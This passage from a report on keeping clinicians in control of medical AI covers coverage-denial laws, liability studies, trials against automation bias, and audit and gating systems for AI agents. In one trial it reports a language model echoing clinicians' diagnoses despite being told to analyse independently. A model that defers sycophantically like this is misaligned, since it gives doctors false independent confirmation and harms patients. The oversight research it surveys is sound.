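Several states have legislated against the practice alleged in the UnitedHealth case. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows only a physician or another qualified health professional to deny or reduce care because it is not medically necessary. It also requires an insurer's software to consider the patient's own medical history and not rely solely on group data. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to review each such denial personally, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on a recommendation from another source. Texas goes further and bars automated systems from making such a denial, even in part.

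These laws are meant to keep agency from shifting to the software, but a doctor's signature is poor evidence that they have succeeded. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. If the figure is right, a doctor formally made each decision without time to read the patient's file. That practice would be harder to defend under Arizona's wording than under a law that only requires a physician to make the decision, but a regulator would still need records of how the reviewers worked.

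The state laws also do not cover everyone, because federal law largely prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage plans, which are the subject of the UnitedHealth case, and health plans that large employers fund themselves. The American Medical Informatics Association's *Proposed Policy Positions* warns that differing state rules could lead to inconsistent decisions in comparable cases, and favors a federal standard. But a weak federal standard that overrode state laws might protect patients less.

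### Blame for following and for refusing

If a patient is harmed, a court usually applies ordinary negligence law. It asks whether the clinician's care fell below that of a reasonably competent peer and whether this caused the harm. The same test applies when the clinician had advice from software. The doctor in the sepsis example could therefore face a claim for following a false alert or for overriding a correct one, though neither mistake is automatically negligent. If she follows a false alert and the antibiotic injures the patient, the patient's lawyer will ask why she did not examine the patient first. If the patient dies after she overrides a correct alert, the log will contain the warning she received.

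Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the legally safest course for doctors is to provide the accepted standard of care, whatever the software recommends. On this view, the law encourages doctors to use AI to confirm their decisions and discourages them from following unusual advice, even when it is right. This could change as AI becomes part of accepted care, because a doctor who ignored it would be departing from the standard.

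In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) used about 1,300 American adults as mock jurors to estimate how juries would respond. They gave participants an account of a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer, and randomly varied the information about AI. The table gives the approximate share who sided with the patient.

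| What participants learned | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50% | 64% |
| AI detected the abnormality | 73% | 79% |

A radiologist who overrode a correct AI finding was therefore in a worse position than one who made the same mistake without AI. She gained little protection when the AI made the same mistake as she did, and the small differences in the second row could be due to chance. Participants tended to blame the radiologist less if they were told how often the AI was wrong, so information about reliability may protect clinicians as well as patients.

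These results suggest that fear of a lawsuit encourages radiologists to act on AI findings they doubt. Suppose software flags 100 scans that a radiologist considers normal, and she is right about 95. If she overrides all 100, she misses five abnormalities, each with a recorded warning. If she orders further tests for all 100, 95 patients have an unnecessary test, but few will be injured badly enough to sue. Ordering the tests is legally safer for her, whether or not it is better for patients. The pressure to agree with the AI is weaker when it finds nothing, because agreeing then provides little legal protection.

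Bernstein and colleagues did not test a case in which a radiologist accepted a false finding and the patient was harmed, so their results cannot show how jurors would compare the two mistakes. An earlier experiment with about 2,000 American adults, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), did vary whether the doctor took the AI's advice. In every version, the doctor chose a drug dose after receiving the advice and the patient was harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably if he accepted the advice. When it recommended something unusual, rejecting the advice did not give him similar protection.

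Both experiments point towards deference, though the second suggests that jurors may be more tolerant of innovative AI advice than Price and colleagues expected. The participants read a short account and answered alone, without the expert witnesses, judge's instructions and group discussion that real juries have. Most claims also end without a jury. The experiments are still relevant to control, because a doctor's behaviour depends on what she thinks a jury would do.

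### Proposals to share liability

A court can already hold several parties liable for one injury. Suppose it awards a patient $1 million and assigns 50% of the fault to the doctor, 30% to the hospital and 20% to the developer. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the whole sum from any of them, and whoever pays can then seek the others' shares from them. Giorgetti and colleagues warn that the doctor's share may still exceed her contribution to the injury, a result also expected under the "liability sink" argument. They add that nobody has settled which factors should determine the shares. If the hospital's contract protects the developer from claims, the hospital may also have to pay the developer's $200,000.

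**Developers.** An EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective but not that the developer was careless, and a court may presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. This helps with a fault such as a blood result in the wrong units, but less when a sound tool gives a wrong answer, because being wrong in 10% of cases does not necessarily make software defective. Developers may also argue that the doctor should have caught the error. The American exemption could strengthen that argument, since software qualifies for it by letting the doctor review the advice.

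There is a good case for holding the hospital liable, because it chooses the tool, sets the alert threshold and decides how many wards one doctor covers. It can also correct problems that no individual could. But a hospital may know little about how a commercial model works. It might also protect itself by ordering staff to follow every alert, which would reduce doctors' control as well as their liability.

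Hospitals that use outside AI agents may find it hard to establish what went wrong. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) argue in *Redrawing the AI Map* that work can move to an outside agent while responsibility stays with the organisation that uses it. A rule about when to escalate a patient's message might exist only in the agent's instructions, with no owner, test record or history of changes. Their argument is theoretical, but a hospital relying on such a rule would struggle to show a court who had set it.

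*Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* (2021), by Maliha and colleagues, discusses compensation systems like the American scheme for vaccine injuries. Developers or hospitals could pay into a fund, and patients could claim without proving fault. Patients would get money sooner, and doctors would have less reason to practise defensively. But a flat contribution would give a careless developer little reason to improve, so the fund would need to charge more for tools that cause more injuries. Administrators would also have to distinguish injuries caused by AI from the ordinary course of an illness, which is harder when a doctor might have made the same decision alone.

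### Presence and the ability to judge

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Failure it mainly addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA independent-review test | In force, with guidance revised in January | Transparency loss | Whether the clinician has the time and skill to use the information |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Due to apply to medical devices from August 2028 | Erosion of control | How much time overseers get, and whether they can detect errors |
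| Disclosure in certified health records | In force since 2025 unless a final rule repeals it; withdrawal proposed | Transparency loss | Whether anyone reads the information |
| State coverage laws | In force in several states | Shift of agency | Whether the reviewer can depart from the software without penalty |
| Negligence law | In force | None directly; it compensates patients afterwards | Whether fear of a lawsuit pushes clinicians to defer |

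The state coverage laws are the most likely to ensure only that a person is present, because an insurer can meet their basic requirement with a hurried physician. Arizona's requirement of independent judgement is better, but outsiders cannot easily see whether a physician has exercised it. The FDA's test can establish that the grounds for a recommendation are available, but not that anyone could use them to find a mistake.

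AMIA argues that having a clinician check the output is not enough, because the clinician has limited information at that moment. It calls for human oversight at four stages: the design of a tool, its use with patients, the decision to deploy it and the monitoring that follows. In the sepsis case, the committee that lowered the threshold would also be an overseer, with a duty to find out how the change affected the alerts. Article 26 partly provides for this broader oversight by requiring hospitals to monitor their systems.

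None of these rules expressly requires a hospital to test whether its clinicians can still do the work without the tool. Article 26 requires competence and training, which a hospital would probably document with qualifications and course certificates. The Polish endoscopists would have passed such a check even after their detection rate fell.

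## Trials of ways to keep clinicians in control

European law will require hospitals to appoint competent overseers but does not specify how to keep those overseers competent. Researchers have proposed several remedies and tested some in randomised experiments, nearly always using written or recorded cases rather than live care.

| What the remedy changes | Failure it mainly addresses | Evidence so far |
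|---|---|---|
| When the advice appears | Shift of agency | Several experiments, with conflicting results |
| What accompanies the advice | Transparency loss and shift of agency | A few experiments on written cases |
| Whether the advice appears | Shift of agency | One experiment on written cases |
| How much unaided practice clinicians keep | Erosion of control | Proposals, and indirect evidence from colonoscopy |
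| What record an AI agent leaves | Transparency loss | Demonstrations on past patients' records |

### Judging before seeing the advice

The simplest proposal is for a doctor to record her own diagnosis before she sees the AI's. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, a theoretical article, explains that this might help because a doctor who has already thought of several diagnoses can compare them with the AI's, whereas seeing a well-explained suggestion first may keep her from thinking of any others. The article recommends that she think of at least one alternative and ask what observation would show that the AI was wrong.

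*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* reports an experiment in which physicians thought aloud while diagnosing cases without AI advice, with advice shown beside the clinical information, or with advice shown after an initial diagnosis. They were most accurate when the advice came after their own diagnosis and least accurate without any advice. Those who made a diagnosis before seeing the advice also examined the clinical information more thoroughly and were better at telling correct from incorrect advice.

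In the skin-disease experiment by Xu and colleagues, some of the 153 primary care physicians diagnosed each photograph before seeing the AI's suggestion, and others saw the suggestion first. The order did not affect overall accuracy, but when a language model explained the suggestion, seeing it first raised the share of "deferential" physicians by 19 percentage points. Columbia DBMI reports that the researchers did not expect to see this pattern so clearly in experienced clinicians.

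However, each of the eight groups had only about 19 physicians, so 19 points represents about four people. The measure can also count a physician's own errors as deference. Final accuracy was about the same in either order, although Xu and colleagues report that when the AI was wrong, results were worse with its suggestion first.

Having doctors judge a case before they see the AI's advice may reduce deference without improving accuracy, because it can also make them reject good advice. Suppose an AI is right about 90 of 100 patients. If judging first leads a doctor to keep her own correct answer in two more of the 10 cases where the AI is wrong, but also to keep her own wrong answer in two more of the 90 where it is right, her overall accuracy stays the same.

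Doctors do resist good advice after committing to an answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists who had already estimated the share of tumour cells were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their estimates, whether or not the suggestions were correct. Dermatology physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues also answered before seeing the AI's answer. They failed to adopt the AI's answer about 36% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, and abandoned their own about 35% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer first, so neither shows how much answering first contributed to these results.

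This resistance may be greatest in difficult cases. *The Devil's Advocate* describes an experiment in which 30 experienced rehabilitation physicians diagnosed swallowing disorders from video. Diagnosing before they saw the AI's advice helped them with cases of medium difficulty but could make them less accurate on hard ones. According to the article, this is because experts who have already made a diagnosis feel that contradictory advice challenges their professional identity. Showing the advice alongside the video reduced this resistance but risked automation bias in simpler cases.

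Making a judgment before seeing the AI's answer also failed to protect clinicians when the AI malfunctioned. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but its actual accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, then 50%, and finally zero. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer first, while the others answered first and could then revise.

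In the last ten recordings, participants who had answered before seeing the AI's answer were right 52% of the time after seeing it, compared with 65% for those who saw it first. By a rough calculation, a gap that large in one block could be due to chance, but there was no sign that judging first helped. The participants' unaided answers had not become less accurate, but they often changed a correct answer when they saw that the AI disagreed. Their confidence in their own judgement fell faster than their trust in the AI, and only 6 of the 48 reported noticing the AI's decline before the researchers asked specifically about changes.

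These participants could do little about a disagreement except replay the same recording, much like the radiologists estimating a child's bone age, who looked again at the same X-ray. The physicians in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* could also consider the AI's reasons. Judging first may therefore help mainly when a doctor has further evidence to settle a disagreement, though neither experiment tested this explanation.

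The order in which the clinician and the AI answer can affect the AI's answer as well as the clinician's. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who answered first pasted their answers into the chat with the case. The researchers had instructed the model to analyse each case independently, but its answer included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 14 of 29 sampled cases, compared with 1 of 29 when the model went first. A clinician could easily mistake this agreement for independent confirmation.

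The title of a later paper from the same research group, *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026), indicates that clinicians' influence on the AI can help or harm. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* suggests recording the clinician's and the model's judgements separately before either influences the other. Software could do this by sending the model only the case, but the article presents the idea as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

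Judging a case before seeing the AI's opinion also takes time. In Everett's trial, it added an average of 57 seconds per case, a difference that could have been due to chance. The average rose to 92 seconds when the researchers excluded participants who had not followed the instructions. At 92 seconds each, 30 alerts would take 46 minutes of a night shift, though a doctor could probably judge an alert faster than these cases, which took more than ten minutes each. Clinicians who judged first also scored 8.9 percentage points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw the AI's opinion first.

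Some hospitals already use this order in patient care, including those in the Swedish study that used AI as a third reader and the American hospital with three radiology tools. Neither study compared it with the reverse order in a randomized trial.

### Changing what accompanies the advice

A cue beside the advice could show a busy doctor which recommendations to check. The Lahore research group that had planted errors in ChatGPT's advice tested such cues in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). Seventy-two physicians with at least ten hours of training in language models each worked through six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

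The control group saw the recommendations alone. The other group also saw two cues.

- A general cue reported ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to give the physicians realistic expectations.
- A cue for each case gave the recommendation an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light. The rating was the average of ratings from three other language models.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9. That is about half the 14-point drop that planted errors caused among physicians in the group's earlier trial, although the two trials used different models and participants. The physicians saw both cues together, so it is unclear which one helped.

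The traffic light also moves part of the checking from the doctor to three other models. This may be worthwhile, since the models can check every recommendation, which a doctor cannot do. But if she examines only those marked red, the models' ratings and whoever set the colour thresholds in effect determine where she uses her judgement.

Planted errors may make the light look more reliable than it would be in a hospital. The researchers wrote the errors themselves, so the other models had no particular reason to make them too. Language models learn from similar material, so other models are more likely to share a mistake that ChatGPT makes on its own. Suppose a tool makes 100 mistakes. If the light turns red for 80, the doctor gets some reassurance about the other 20. If the models share many of the tool's mistakes and the light turns red for only 40, she gets some reassurance about 60, and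 she may check those less carefully than she would have without a light.

Physicians can also treat citations as cues to accept an AI answer. Chanda and colleagues found that, among the dermatology physicians who had first answered wrongly, 77% adopted a correct AI answer if they thought a source supported it, compared with 34% if they did not. But apparent support also made physicians less likely to reject wrong answers.

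Another approach is to make the advice less prescriptive, so that doctors have to make more of the decision themselves. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 228 American critical care physicians. Each chose fluids and drugs to support blood pressure in up to six difficult sepsis cases, one without AI. A panel of five experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

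| What physicians saw | Chose an optimal treatment | Would have done so by always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The less prescriptive formats did not help. Physicians who saw a single recommendation made significantly better decisions than those who saw options to avoid, though no format differed significantly from having no advice. The recommendations were often poor, and physicians did better than the advice partly by adjusting it, for example by choosing a slightly different dose. Some said that disagreeing with a recommendation made them think harder about the patient. Several who saw a list of options were confused when the options contradicted each other.

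The single recommendation still caused some over-reliance. Physicians chose the exact treatment it named in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% without advice, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. Even so, the result counts against the assumption, also found in the FDA's guidance, that a list of options leaves clinicians freer to use their own judgement than a single answer does. The physicians were all specialists working on cases from their own field, and generalists may be less able to adjust a bad recommendation.

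### Withholding doubtful advice

In selective prediction, a tool shows its output only when its confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise displays an instruction for the clinician to decide without it. A higher threshold withholds more incorrect advice, but also more correct advice.

The results in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* imply that Decision2Care was right in about 75% of the 277 cases where it was less confident. Withholding its advice in those cases would hide about 207 correct diagnoses as well as about 70 wrong ones. This would benefit patients only if doctors did better on those cases without the advice than with it.

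Developers usually estimate the benefit of selective prediction by assuming that clinicians who are told the AI has withheld its output will decide as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine American states. The experiment concerned acute respiratory failure, as did their separate 2023 study of heat maps.

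Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The AI scored the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease separately, so it could withhold one score and show the other two. Some clinicians saw every score. Others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of any score that was likely to mislead them. These clinicians first had to confirm they understood that the message was not an opinion about the patient. The table shows their decisions about conditions where the AI's prediction was potentially harmful.

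| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the prediction eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. For every 100 treatments that patients needed, clinicians missed 11 more when the AI withheld its prediction than when they worked without AI. They may have taken the message as a hint that the patient did not have the condition, or they may have focused on the conditions whose scores they could see. In either case, they had not regained full control of the decision. This matters for conditions such as sepsis, where missing a treatment can do much more harm than giving an unnecessary one.

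The effect may weaken with experience. Among clinicians who had used decision-support tools before, withholding raised the rate of missed treatments by 2 percentage points, compared with 13 among those who had not. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so familiarity may not explain the difference. Tiredness may explain part of the difference between working with and without AI, because clinicians always did the cases without AI first.

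The experiment tested selective prediction under favorable conditions. The researchers used the correct diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, so only about 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. A real tool has to rely on its own confidence estimates, and Decision2Care would withhold far more correct advice.

### Keeping up unaided practice

Changes to the interface cannot restore a skill that a clinician has lost. Hospitals have begun to adopt safeguards intended to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement, according to *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026). One obvious measure is to schedule regular work without AI, but no trial seems to have tested whether this prevents deskilling.

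The colonoscopy studies provide mixed, indirect evidence. At the four Polish centres, endoscopists still performed 648 of 1,382 colonoscopies without AI after the software arrived. If AI caused the fall in their detection rate, doing nearly half their work unaided did not prevent it. At the Japanese centre, where half the rooms lacked the software, doctors who started with higher detection rates continued to improve. It is therefore unclear whether one AI-free day a week would be far too little or more than enough.

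A doctor who has lost skill, not just attention, also needs feedback. She gets little in an AI-free clinic because nobody tells her which polyps she missed.

Working without AI can also harm patients. In the Norwegian trial, less experienced endoscopists found a polyp in 39.5% of colonoscopies with AI and 31.9% before they had it. At those rates, if they worked without AI in one procedure in ten, they would miss polyps in about eight more patients per 1,000. Practising on recorded examinations would avoid this harm. If experts had already marked every polyp in the recordings, doctors could get feedback and the hospital could see whether their skill was declining. But doctors cannot learn from recordings how to move the camera well enough to expose the whole bowel wall.

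Clinicians could get some practice in every case by making their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that this may help preserve diagnostic skill, but their experiment was too short to test the idea, and the approach did not improve accuracy in it. *When AI Becomes the First Consultant* proposes that medical learners also interpret the findings and list possible diagnoses before they consult AI, but describes this proposal as conceptual and not experimentally validated.

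### Recording what an agent did

AI agents take many steps between receiving a case and proposing an action, and a clinician who sees only the proposal cannot tell which step went wrong. An audit trail records these steps. For one patient with pain after gallbladder surgery, Decision2Care's log records the probability of a blood clot in the lungs as 0.45 after an abdominal scan and 0.96 after a chest scan.

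When the researchers reran cases without two enzyme test results, the agent's accuracy on patients with pancreatitis fell by 54 percentage points. Removing the imaging reports made no difference. These results are better evidence of what the agent relied on than an explanation a language model writes afterwards, because they show how accuracy changes when information is removed.

In *ClinGuard*, Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026) propose checking an agent's actions before they take effect. For example, if an agent tries to arrange a patient's move from hospital to a nursing facility, separate software compares the request with a fixed copy of the patient's data and with the hospital's written rules. It then approves the request, returns it for revision, blocks it or refers it to staff. High-risk clinical orders remain drafts until an authorised clinician signs them.

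ClinGuard then stores the proposal, the evidence, the version of the rules and the verdict. Each entry also contains a hash, a short code calculated from the previous entry. If someone alters an old entry, the code calculated from it no longer matches the one stored in the next entry, which reveals the change. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this does not by itself stop a person with privileged access from deleting the end of the record or replacing it.

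The design would make actions more transparent and easier to trace, because every set of rules must have a named owner. After an incident, a hospital would know who had written an escalation rule. But checking actions against rules also gives more power to the people who write them. If a rule is wrong, the software will consistently approve bad actions, even though it records them accurately.

Neither ClinGuard nor Decision2Care has a track record in live care. Wu and colleagues have demonstrated parts of ClinGuard on past patient data and propose a pilot at Duke University. A pilot should measure how much of the system's record people read. Decision2Care answers an average of 233 questions per case, so 20 patients would generate more than 4,600 entries. No doctor could review that many during a shift, so a hospital would have to pay someone else to examine a sample and give that person the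 authority to suspend the agent.
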